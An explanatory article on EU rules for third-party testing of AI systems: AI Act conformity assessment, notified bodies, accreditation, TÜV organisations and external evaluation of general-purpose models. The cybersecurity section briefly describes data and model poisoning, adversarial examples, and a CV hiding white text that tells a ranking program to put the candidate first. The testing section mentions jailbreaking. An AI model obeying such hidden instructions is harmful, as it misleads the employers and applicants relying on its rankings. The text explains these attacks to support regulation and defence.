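# Third-party testing of AI systems for robustness and security, and the role of TÜV and other accredited bodies

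## What conformity assessment, accreditation and TÜV organisations are

Third-party testing of an AI system is an examination by an organisation that neither built the system nor plans to use it. In the European Union, such testing is part of an older body of product-safety law that also covers toys, lifts and pressure vessels. The AI Act, in force since August 2024 and amended in July 2026, extended that law to AI. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to diagnose patients. Among other things, these systems must be robust, meaning they can keep working when something goes wrong, and secure, meaning they can withstand attacks. Some of Europe's best-known testers are the TÜV organisations, a group of German and Austrian companies that began as inspectors of steam boilers.

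Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets a set of requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from a 2008 EU regulation, which covers products, processes, services, systems, people and organisations. Conformity assessment includes testing, inspection and certification. A test measures a property by a fixed procedure, for example the share of X-rays that a program reads correctly. An inspection relies more on the inspector's professional judgement. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that the requirements are met, and it is usually based on a good deal of evidence besides tests. *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together as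 one item that an assessment under the Act covers. Others include the provider's risk management, training data quality, technical documentation and arrangements for human oversight.

Practitioners also classify assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the customer does the checking, as when a hospital tests a diagnostic program on its own old scans before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the checking is done by an organisation with no stake in the product as maker or buyer. The organisation is independent only in that sense, because the maker usually pays its fee.

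### How EU product law works

European lawmakers used to write every technical and administrative requirement into the law itself. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a notice from the Slovenian certification company SIQ, dates the change to 1985. Under the "New Approach" introduced then, laws contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. In 2008 lawmakers added common rules on accreditation, market surveillance and assessment procedures, and the resulting system is called the New Legislative Framework. The European Commission explains the whole system in its *‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). The guide is not legally binding but is key to interpreting the rules, according to *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) from the British accountancy body ICAEW.

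The Act states in general terms what a high-risk AI system must achieve. European standards organisations write harmonised standards, at the Commission's request, that turn those terms into technical requirements. Using these standards is voluntary, as the European Parliament (2025) stated in a resolution on the framework. A provider (the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name) has a strong reason to follow them, though, because its system is then presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. If no suitable standard is ready, the Commission can issue "common specifications" instead.

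The provider then draws up technical documentation and puts the system through the assessment procedure that the law prescribes for it. After that, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, which is also found on chargers and toys. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines the CE mark as a marking by which a *provider* indicates conformity. For most products, the mark is the maker's own statement, made under legal liability. No authority awards it, though many buyers take it for official approval.

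For some products the maker's word is not enough, and a notified body must check first. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has designated for this work and reported to the Commission. How much it does depends on the procedure. EU law has a menu of eight, the "modules" A to H:

- Under Module A the manufacturer does everything itself.
- Under Module B a notified body examines the product's design or a specimen of it.
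- Under Module H1 a notified body assesses the design together with the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning the written rules and routines by which the company develops and checks its products.

Jacobs and colleagues point out that the AI Act's third-party procedure, in Annex VII, largely mirrors Module H1. Most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and education, involve no notified body. Where a notified body does take part, the provider still signs the declaration, affixes the mark and is responsible for the system. Once the system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can examine it and order the provider to correct or withdraw it.

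This framework is about to change. The Commission has announced reviews of the rules on standards, the rules on market surveillance and the New Legislative Framework itself, known together as the "European product act" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In October 2026 it proposed cutting the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act, lists late standards and late national assessment arrangements among the reasons compliance became a heavier burden for AI providers than lawmakers had expected.

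### Robustness and security in Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act is a good example of an essential requirement. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. It sets no thresholds and only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so the thresholds have to come from standards or from the provider.

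The fourth paragraph covers robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may arise within it or in its surroundings, in particular when it interacts with people or other systems. For example, a program that ranks job applications will receive some crooked scans, two-column CVs and dates in unfamiliar formats. A robust program reads these correctly, or notices that it cannot and passes the file to a person. Passing the file on is a fail-safe. The Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75*, gives a similar example of a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it meets certain anomalies or leaves the limits set for its operation. The Act also permits backup systems as a way to achieve robustness.

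The fourth paragraph also covers systems that keep learning after sale. If the ranking program learns from the hires that its own rankings produced, an early bias can grow stronger. The developer must remove or reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible.

Security, which the Act calls cybersecurity, is the subject of the fifth paragraph. It concerns "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". With the same ranking program, an applicant might hide a line of white text on a white page, invisible to a human reader, instructing the program to put this candidate first. Among the attacks specific to AI that the paragraph covers are:

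- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data from which the system learns;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a ready-made component that the developer builds in;
- adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to cause a mistake (the white text belongs here);
- confidentiality attacks, which aim to extract secret data or the model itself.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets both paragraphs as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance. On this reading, the fourth paragraph covers disruptions caused by accident or circumstance, and the fifth covers those caused by an adversary. The distinction matters to readers of test reports because machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for both, and speak of "adversarial robustness" when someone causes the disturbance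 on purpose, which the Act treats as a matter of cybersecurity.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets them is also treated as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. This does not extend to Article 15's robustness requirements.

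### Accreditation and notification

EU law has two procedures to guard against incompetence in the organisations that carry out outside checks. People often confuse the two, partly because the same organisation tends to go through both.

In accreditation, a national body assesses a laboratory or certification company against international standards and confirms that it is competent to carry out a specific activity. Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 allows each member state only one accreditation body, which acts as a non-profit public authority and continues to monitor the organisations it has accredited. Germany's is the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle (DAkkS), whose staff wrote the Jacobs article. Accreditation for testing toys therefore does not show that a laboratory can test AI.

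The standards belong to a series whose numbers begin at 17000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These matter most for AI:

- ISO/IEC 17025 is for testing and calibration laboratories, which must show that they have competent staff, suitable equipment and valid methods, and that their results are reliable.
- ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, services and processes. They must evaluate the product under a defined scheme and leave the decision on the certificate to someone who did not do the evaluation.
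- ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that certify management systems. They must use competent, impartial auditors and return for regular surveillance audits after issuing a certificate.

A fourth standard, ISO/IEC 17020, is for inspection bodies. The choice of standard matters because a body experienced in auditing a company's paperwork may have little experience in examining products. European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, publishes non-binding advice on which standard suits which legal procedure. It recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for the procedure in Annex VII of the AI Act, because that procedure includes an assessment of technical documentation as well as an audit of the quality management system. It recommends ISO/IEC 17021-1 for some procedures under other product laws, such as those on radio equipment, with the added requirement that the auditors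 know the product.

Notification gives a body legal standing. The *Notification* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for telecommunications and other networks, describes it as the official message to the Commission and the other member states that a body has passed verification and been designated. A notifying authority in each country makes that decision separately for each law. Under the AI Act, only notified bodies may perform third-party conformity assessment. The page applies this restriction to all conformity assessment under the Act, but most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

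Accreditation is the preferred way for a candidate to prove its technical competence to the notifying authority, but it does not make the candidate a notified body. For example, a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 to test image-recognition software can sell test reports to anyone, and a provider can include them in its technical documentation. The laboratory still cannot issue the certificate that the law requires from a notified body. Notification under one law also does not carry over freely to another. A body designated for medical devices needs a separate designation for the AI Act. However, during a transition period of 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies already notified under certain product laws may assess AI in those products under certain conditions.

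### The TÜV organisations

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. The first of these associations was founded after a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in January 1865, killing one man and injuring four others. *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* (2015) attributes the explosion to too little water, too much pressure and poor maintenance. Boiler owners in Baden responded by setting up a society for the inspection and insurance of steam boilers on 6 January 1866. TÜV SÜD (2016), which traces its origins to that society, counts 22 founding companies, while other accounts give 20. The society followed the model of a steam users' association formed earlier by manufacturers in Manchester, which TÜV NORD's *A brief history of the steam engine* describes as the first technical inspection association in the world. Hamburg's boiler operators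 and shipping companies followed Mannheim's example in 1869.

Boiler owners formed associations with their own inspectors, and from 1871 members were exempt from inspection by state officials. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* attributes the end of state inspections to the success of the Mannheim society. Boilers continued to explode, however, and DW, the German broadcaster, mentions an explosion in Eschweiler as late as 1881. It is hard to say how much of the later improvement came from inspection and how much from better steel and riveting, and TÜV companies themselves wrote several of the histories. The inspectors' remit later grew to include lifts, pressure vessels, power plants and, from the start of the twentieth century, motor vehicles, according to TÜV Rheinland.

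The three large TÜV groups are TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD. TÜV Rheinland had 25,900 employees and revenue of €2.71 billion in 2024, more than half of it from outside Germany. TÜV SÜD is of similar size and TÜV NORD is somewhat smaller. There are also TÜV Hessen, TÜV Thüringen, TÜV Saarland and TÜV Austria. These are separate companies that compete with one another, and two attempted mergers among the large groups, in 2007 and 2008, collapsed partly over antitrust concerns. They share the TÜV brand, some joint projects and a lobbying association, the TÜV-Verband, which has offices in Berlin and Brussels and represents them to governments and the public. They also have a joint company for AI, TÜV AI.Lab, which works on methods for testing AI systems.

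None of these companies is a public authority. Registered associations, the successors of the old boiler societies, hold at least 25.1 per cent of every company with TÜV in its name. TÜV Hessen comes closest to being state-owned, with the state of Hesse holding 45 per cent and TÜV SÜD the rest. The German state does, however, entrust TÜV companies with some official tasks. The best known is the periodic roadworthiness inspection of cars, which Germans call "going to the TÜV" even when a competitor such as Dekra does it.

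The legal effect of a TÜV company's assessment therefore depends on the role in which the company acted, and a TÜV mark alone is not a legal approval. When a TÜV company examines a medical device as a notified body, it issues a certificate without which the manufacturer may not sell the device. The same company can also test a chatbot at the developer's request, against a standard or a list of criteria that the two have agreed on, and award a mark for it. Trademark law protects that mark against imitators, and customers may value it, but it does not change the developer's duties under the AI Act. A buyer can tell which kind of check took place from the CE mark, which is followed by a notified body's identification number if that body was responsible for the conformity assessment under the AI Act.

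## When a provider of a high-risk AI system must accept outside testing

Article 43 of the AI Act determines whether a provider may assess its own high-risk system or must use an outside assessor, called a notified body. This depends mostly on why the system is high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I. Most providers in the Annex III group will never need a notified body, but most in the Annex I group will, because AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside check.

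These duties do not bind providers until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The July 2026 amendment rewrote the third paragraph of Article 43, which covers products. Holistic AI's *Article 43* gives the amended text, but the European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the old paragraph, with a notice that it is out of date.

### Biometric systems

Biometric systems are the only ones for which the AI Act's own assessment procedure can involve a notified body. Annex III names three kinds:

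- A remote biometric identification system recognises people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database.
- A biometric categorisation system sorts people into groups by sensitive traits that it infers from such data.
- An emotion recognition system infers feelings or intentions from the same kind of data.

A phone's face unlock is not high-risk under the Act because it only verifies that a person is who they claim to be.

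The provider of a biometric system may use internal control, meaning that it checks the system itself, only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where the Commission has issued them, common specifications. Even then it may choose a notified body instead. The notified body becomes compulsory in any of these situations:

- No harmonised standard exists and the Commission has issued no common specifications.
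- A harmonised standard exists, but the provider has not applied it or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has published the standard with a restriction. The notified body is then compulsory only for the restricted part.

The law lets providers of biometric identification systems assess their own systems if they apply the relevant standards or common specifications from the Commission. Summaries often omit this option. INNOQ's *Article 43*, a plain-language summary from a software consultancy, says these systems require assessment by a notified body. That may still be true in practice for a while. EU legislators cited late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If the standards for biometric systems are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission has not issued common specifications,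 every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body.

A provider that follows most of a standard but departs from it on, say, accuracy in poor light must put the whole system through the notified body's procedure. But the provider itself judges whether it has applied a standard in full, and nobody confirms that judgement before the sale. A provider that interprets a standard loosely can therefore avoid the outside check until a market surveillance authority investigates.

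Suppose a company sells cameras and software that let casinos spot banned gamblers among their guests. The software compares every guest's face with a database without the guest's active involvement, so this is remote biometric identification. If no harmonised standard or common specifications exist, the company must have a notified body assess the system. It may choose any body designated for such systems, in any member state. If the Commission later issues common specifications and the company applies them in full, it may assess its next system itself.

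If a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, needs a notified body, the market surveillance authority acts as one, where a company such as TÜV SÜD might otherwise do so. The same public authority therefore approves the system before use and supervises it afterwards. For police and migration systems, member states must give this role to their data protection authority or to another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. For EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor has this role.

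This special rule determines who does the assessment only when the notified-body procedure applies. So a company that has applied the relevant standards in full may assess its own facial recognition system, even if the customer is a police force. The rule also doesn't cover police software that uses no biometrics, such as a program that estimates how reliable a piece of evidence is. Such software falls under internal control, like the other uses in Annex III.

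### Other listed uses

The rest of Annex III covers critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. For all of these, Article 43 prescribes internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. Jacobs and colleagues point out that this is a one-time exercise. Only the procedure with a notified body includes later surveillance of the provider's quality management.

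Harmonised standards do not affect the choice of procedure here. A company that sells exam-grading software still assesses its own system, even if it follows none of the standards. The only consequence is that it loses the presumption that the system meets the legal requirements and has to show compliance in some other way.

A CV-screening tool is the standard example. The employment part of Annex III lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a uniform layout might qualify. A tool that ranks applicants is always high-risk, because it profiles people and the Act allows no exemption for listed systems that do this. The provider carries out the assessment, and no outside body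 has to test the tool before it is sold, though an employer may require an independent test report in the purchase contract.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning and evaluate the system themselves if they suspect the provider has classified it wrongly.

Article 43 allows the Commission, without a new law, to extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to any use that now falls under internal control. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Parliament or the Council can then block the measure within three months, and either can have that period extended by another three. The power does not allow the Commission to exempt biometric systems from outside assessment.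 The Commission has not used it so far, and will have little evidence about how well internal control works until providers have practised it for some time.

### Products with their own safety law

Section A of Annex I lists the product laws that work together with the AI Act. Since July there have been eleven, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. AI in such a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if the product's own law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

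The amendment narrowed both conditions. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count unless its failure would be dangerous in this way. In a lift, a program that detects a passenger caught in the doors is a safety component. A program that shortens waiting times is one only if its failure could hurt someone. If a product needs an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, that check no longer makes the AI in it high-risk.

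Jacobs and colleagues describe a weakness in linking AI risk to older product law. Legislators mostly sorted these products into risk classes before anyone expected them to contain AI. If a product needed no outside check without AI, it usually still needs none after AI is added, even if the AI makes it more dangerous. For example, most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment even in the higher risk classes, so AI in them is not high-risk under the Act and does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

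If a high-risk AI system is covered by a product law, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that law, and the same assessment covers the AI Act's requirements. This applies even if the system is also listed in Annex III. For example, software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first can be both a listed use and a medical device, in which case the provider follows the medical-device procedure.

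The requirements for the assessment changed in July. Under the old text, a product could pass on an examination of its design alone, without any check of how the company manages changes and monitors the product in use. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-off examination proves little about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. The Commission's first proposal for the amendment would have added a check of quality management but dropped the rules on examining the AI system itself, which in their view would have created the opposite gap. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted a text that requires both. It covers the provider's quality management, including later surveillance, and keeps the provisions under which a notified body examines the technical documentation and can run its own tests.

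The amended paragraph also clarifies that a product does not need to be checked by a notified body merely because it contains high-risk AI. Some product laws, such as those for toys and some small boats, let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option when they add high-risk AI.

However, the manufacturer may use the option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A toy maker, for example, would need to follow both the toy standards and a complete set of AI standards, which it cannot do while AI standards are missing. A manufacturer that ignored this condition would be taking a considerable legal risk, because the legislators kept it in the text, although a later sentence in the same paragraph, under which nobody must choose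 an outside check "only because" of the AI, might suggest that the condition does not apply.

The clarification also helps settle whether AI can be high-risk in a product that can avoid the outside check by following standards. The new text supports the view that it can, since it refers to high-risk AI in exactly these products. Before the amendment, Jacobs and colleagues had already rejected the literal reading, under which such a product does not "require" an outside check and its AI is therefore never high-risk. They argued that this reading would leave the condition about AI standards with nothing to apply to.

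A program that marks suspected tumours on X-rays is a medical device. The Medical Devices Regulation puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, and a notified body must take part in assessing devices in those classes, even if the manufacturer follows standards. The notified body assesses the software as a medical device and as a high-risk AI system in one procedure.

The AI part of these assessments may shrink. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt measures that limit particular AI Act requirements where product-specific law already gives equivalent protection. These measures must not lower the overall level of protection. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must also publish guidelines on how manufacturers can combine the two sets of rules without duplicating work.

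### Machinery

Machinery moved in July from Section A to Section B, which also covers cars, aircraft and trains. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to products in Section B. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, as well as its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are separate standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply.

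After the move, the Machinery Regulation alone determines whether a manufacturer needs an outside check. It has its own list of products that always need a notified body. As Jacobs and colleagues note, the list includes safety components and machines "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". For other categories of machinery, manufacturers may assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards.

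A camera system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close needs assessment by a notified body designated under the Machinery Regulation if it uses machine learning and its behaviour continues to evolve. If the manufacturer trains the model once and freezes it before sale, the wording "self-evolving" seems not to fit. Whether the system needs a notified body then depends on the machine's category and whether the manufacturer has applied the standards for it. This is an odd place to draw the line, since a frozen model can also miss a worker in unusual clothing. The Commission's new requirements will have to apply to the frozen model too if it is high-risk, but they will not by themselves require outside testing.

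### Systems under the AI Office's supervision

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the July amendment gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive responsibility for two groups. One consists of systems built on a general-purpose AI model where the same company, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system. The other consists of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under EU law, or are themselves one. Several kinds of system stay with national authorities even if the provider built them on its own model:

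- AI in products covered by Annex I;
- AI for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide;
- AI for the administration of justice.

A new paragraph, Article 75(1e), makes the AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of these systems where Article 43 requires one. The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can immediately withdraw a task from a body that performs it badly. The provider applies to the Commission for the assessment and pays the notified body directly. The Commission appears to choose the notified body, although providers can ordinarily choose any suitable one.

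The paragraph will probably apply to very few systems, because it only changes who organises an outside assessment that Article 43 already requires. Listed uses other than biometrics need no notified body, and AI in Annex I products is among the exceptions for systems built on a company's own model. That leaves only biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied standards.

The provider of an emotion-recognition system may have to accept outside testing. Suppose a company trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to build a system that infers from callers' voices whether they are angry. It sells the system to call centres, which use it only on customers. Using it on employees would fall under the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. The system counts as an emotion recognition system under the Act because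 it works from voices, whereas a chatbot that guesses a customer's mood from typed words alone would not.

The company may assess the system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, it must apply to the Commission, which has a notified body carry out the assessment. If it had built the same system on another firm's model, it would also need a notified body but could choose one itself, and a national authority would supervise the system.

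The legislators seem not to have settled who assesses the system if the company sells it to the police. Article 43 assigns the assessment to the market surveillance authority for police systems, while Article 75 makes the Commission responsible and requires it to use notified bodies. The exceptions in Article 75 cover systems that police authorities provide, but it is unclear whether they also cover systems that companies sell to the police.

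### Tests that authorities can order after sale

A provider that lawfully assesses itself can still face an outside test later. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities the same powers over AI systems that they have over other products. They can demand documents, inspect premises without warning, and buy a product under a false name and reverse-engineer it. They may use some of these powers remotely. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act.

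For high-risk AI systems, authorities can also get full access to the provider's documentation and to the data it used to train, validate and test the system, where their work requires it. The provider may have to open a technical interface so that authorities can examine these remotely.

Source code has stronger protection. An authority must give reasons for requesting it, must need it to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, and must have exhausted the tests and audits possible with the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Suppose that applicants over fifty complain that the CV-screening tool ranks them poorly. The authority would first read the documentation and examine the test data. It could then test the tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. It could demand the code only if these steps left the matter unresolved.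 Even the code might not explain much, because a trained model's behaviour depends largely on numbers learned from data, and the Act does not specify whether "source code" includes them.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system if the documentation does not show whether the system has breached discrimination law, for example. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the requesting body closely.

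The AI Office has the same powers over the systems it supervises, and the amendment specifies some of them. The Office can inspect business premises, order a company to give it access to a system and explain how the system works, and appoint independent experts and auditors to help. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the Office to act, and the Office must state within four months whether it will.

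These powers constrain self-assessment, because a provider knows that an authority may later check its work. But they do not replace a test before sale. An authority chooses which systems to examine and may never examine most of them. By the time it examines one, the system may have been in use for years.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Security testing can also become compulsory through the Cyber Resilience Act. Since July, Article 42 of the AI Act has also contained the rule that compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count as compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union added the rule there only to make the connection easier to find, not to change how the two laws interact.

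The Cyber Resilience Act normally follows Article 43 of the AI Act on who does the testing, so a provider that may assess its AI system itself may also assess the system's cybersecurity. The exception is for products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important" or "critical", such as biometric readers for access control. If such a product is also a high-risk AI system assessed under internal control, its security must go through the Cyber Resilience Act's own procedures, some of which require an outside body. A provider may therefore be allowed to assess its system's robustness itself but still need an outside body to assess its security. These rules do not affect medical devices, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover.

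### When the duties start

The original AI Act would have applied its high-risk rules to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2027. The amendment postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Article 43 has applied since August 2026, but it has no practical effect yet because the legislators postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and require providers to put them through an assessment.

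The Act will apply to systems already on sale by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption has no general end date and applies to a type and model, so one unit lawfully sold by the relevant date exempts all later units of the same design. A company that sells the first copy of its CV-screening tool in November 2027 may go on selling that version for years without any conformity assessment. However, providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

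The grace period gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline. It will protect them for longer if they rarely change their designs. A safety component in a lift may stay the same for a decade, while a recruitment software company will probably want to replace its underlying model much sooner. According to the preamble to the original Act, a significant change is in substance the same as a "substantial modification". Under the definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke, this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

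Such a modification also restarts the procedure for systems that have already passed. If a notified body had to assess the first version, the new version needs another assessment, even if the system stays with the customer already using it. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. A maker of diagnostic software could, for example, state from the start that the program will adjust to each hospital's scanner within fixed limits. If the program later began to look for a different disease, the company would need a new assessment by the notified body.

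### The pending medical-device reform

The conclusion about diagnostic software may change, because on 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (Trevino, 2026), a guest column in a trade publication, lists the main changes as looser classification rules for certain devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification, new pathways for breakthrough products and more predictable timelines at notified bodies.

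If a change to medical-device law moves a device into a class that needs no notified body, the device loses its outside check under that law. The AI in it also stops being high-risk under the product branch of the AI Act, because that branch covers only products that need an outside check. The branch then no longer imposes the requirements that the notified body would have applied to the AI.

The Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, as the legislators have since done with machinery. A manufacturer of diagnostic software in the higher risk classes would still need a notified body, but that body would check robustness and other AI-specific qualities only as far as medical-device law required. The Commission would still have to write the rules that determine how extensive those checks would be.

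The European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The position largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with certain changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, so it has both experience of the work and an interest in the outcome. Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on a final text before the law changes. Until they do, medical devices remain in Section A, and the AI Act's requirements are due to apply to them from 2 August 2028.

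## Outside testing of general-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many tasks, and companies can build them into many products. A developer can release such a model in the EU without a check by a notified body, however powerful the model is. The AI Act's rules on notified bodies are in its chapter on high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model has no fixed use that could make it high-risk. The Act covers these models in a separate chapter, which requires no certificate or CE mark. A biometric system built on the model may still need a check by a notified body.

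The developers of the most capable models must test them, and the European Commission's AI Office can also run its own tests. Outside evaluators take part mainly under a voluntary code of practice. A TÜV company could do this work if it had the right experts, but being a notified body would not qualify it.

### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can fall into this group because its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 2024 Act presumes such capabilities if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also decide to add a model to this group.

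Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the providers of these models must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks.

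The cybersecurity duty for general-purpose models has a different emphasis from the one in Article 15, because a major concern is theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

All four duties fall on the provider, and the article does not mention outside testers. The Act's preamble allows for "internal or independent external testing", so a provider could satisfy the wording of Article 55 with its own staff. The AI Office interprets the article more broadly. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, it calls external evaluators a key element of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and cites Article 55 as the basis. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which interpretation is right.

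Providers can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply, until a harmonised standard for these models exists. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard must show compliance in another way, which the Commission assesses.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

On 10 July 2025, the Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote. Its Safety and Security chapter contains the rules on testing. Providers that sign this chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks before its release, in addition to running their own tests. These risks always include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Evaluations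 must also cover whether the safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its rules.

A provider does not need outside evaluators if its new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and there must be no other sign that it is riskier. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model would often qualify.

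Outside evaluators may never have tested the reference model itself. A provider can use any model that was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, if the provider knows the model well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This gap matters less with each generation, because a new top model will score well above any model from before that date.

The code also exempts a provider that searches for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The provider must have started the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it found. It may then go ahead without outside evaluators, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The code does not set the size of that allowance. A provider that uses either exemption must justify it in its Model Report,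 a document on the model's risks that it sends to the AI Office.

#### Who qualifies

Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models, and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see. For evaluation teams in general, the code lists three signs of competence: a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management, and the provider does not control its conclusions.

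The provider chooses the evaluator, and no authority has to accredit or designate the evaluator first, but the AI Office wants firmer criteria. On 15 July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence, and the Office says its views are open to change.

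The European Commission is also considering "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. It will hold a workshop on the subject in January 2027. The *Call for participants* asks, among other things, how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish and whether a regulator should grade them.

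#### Access and time

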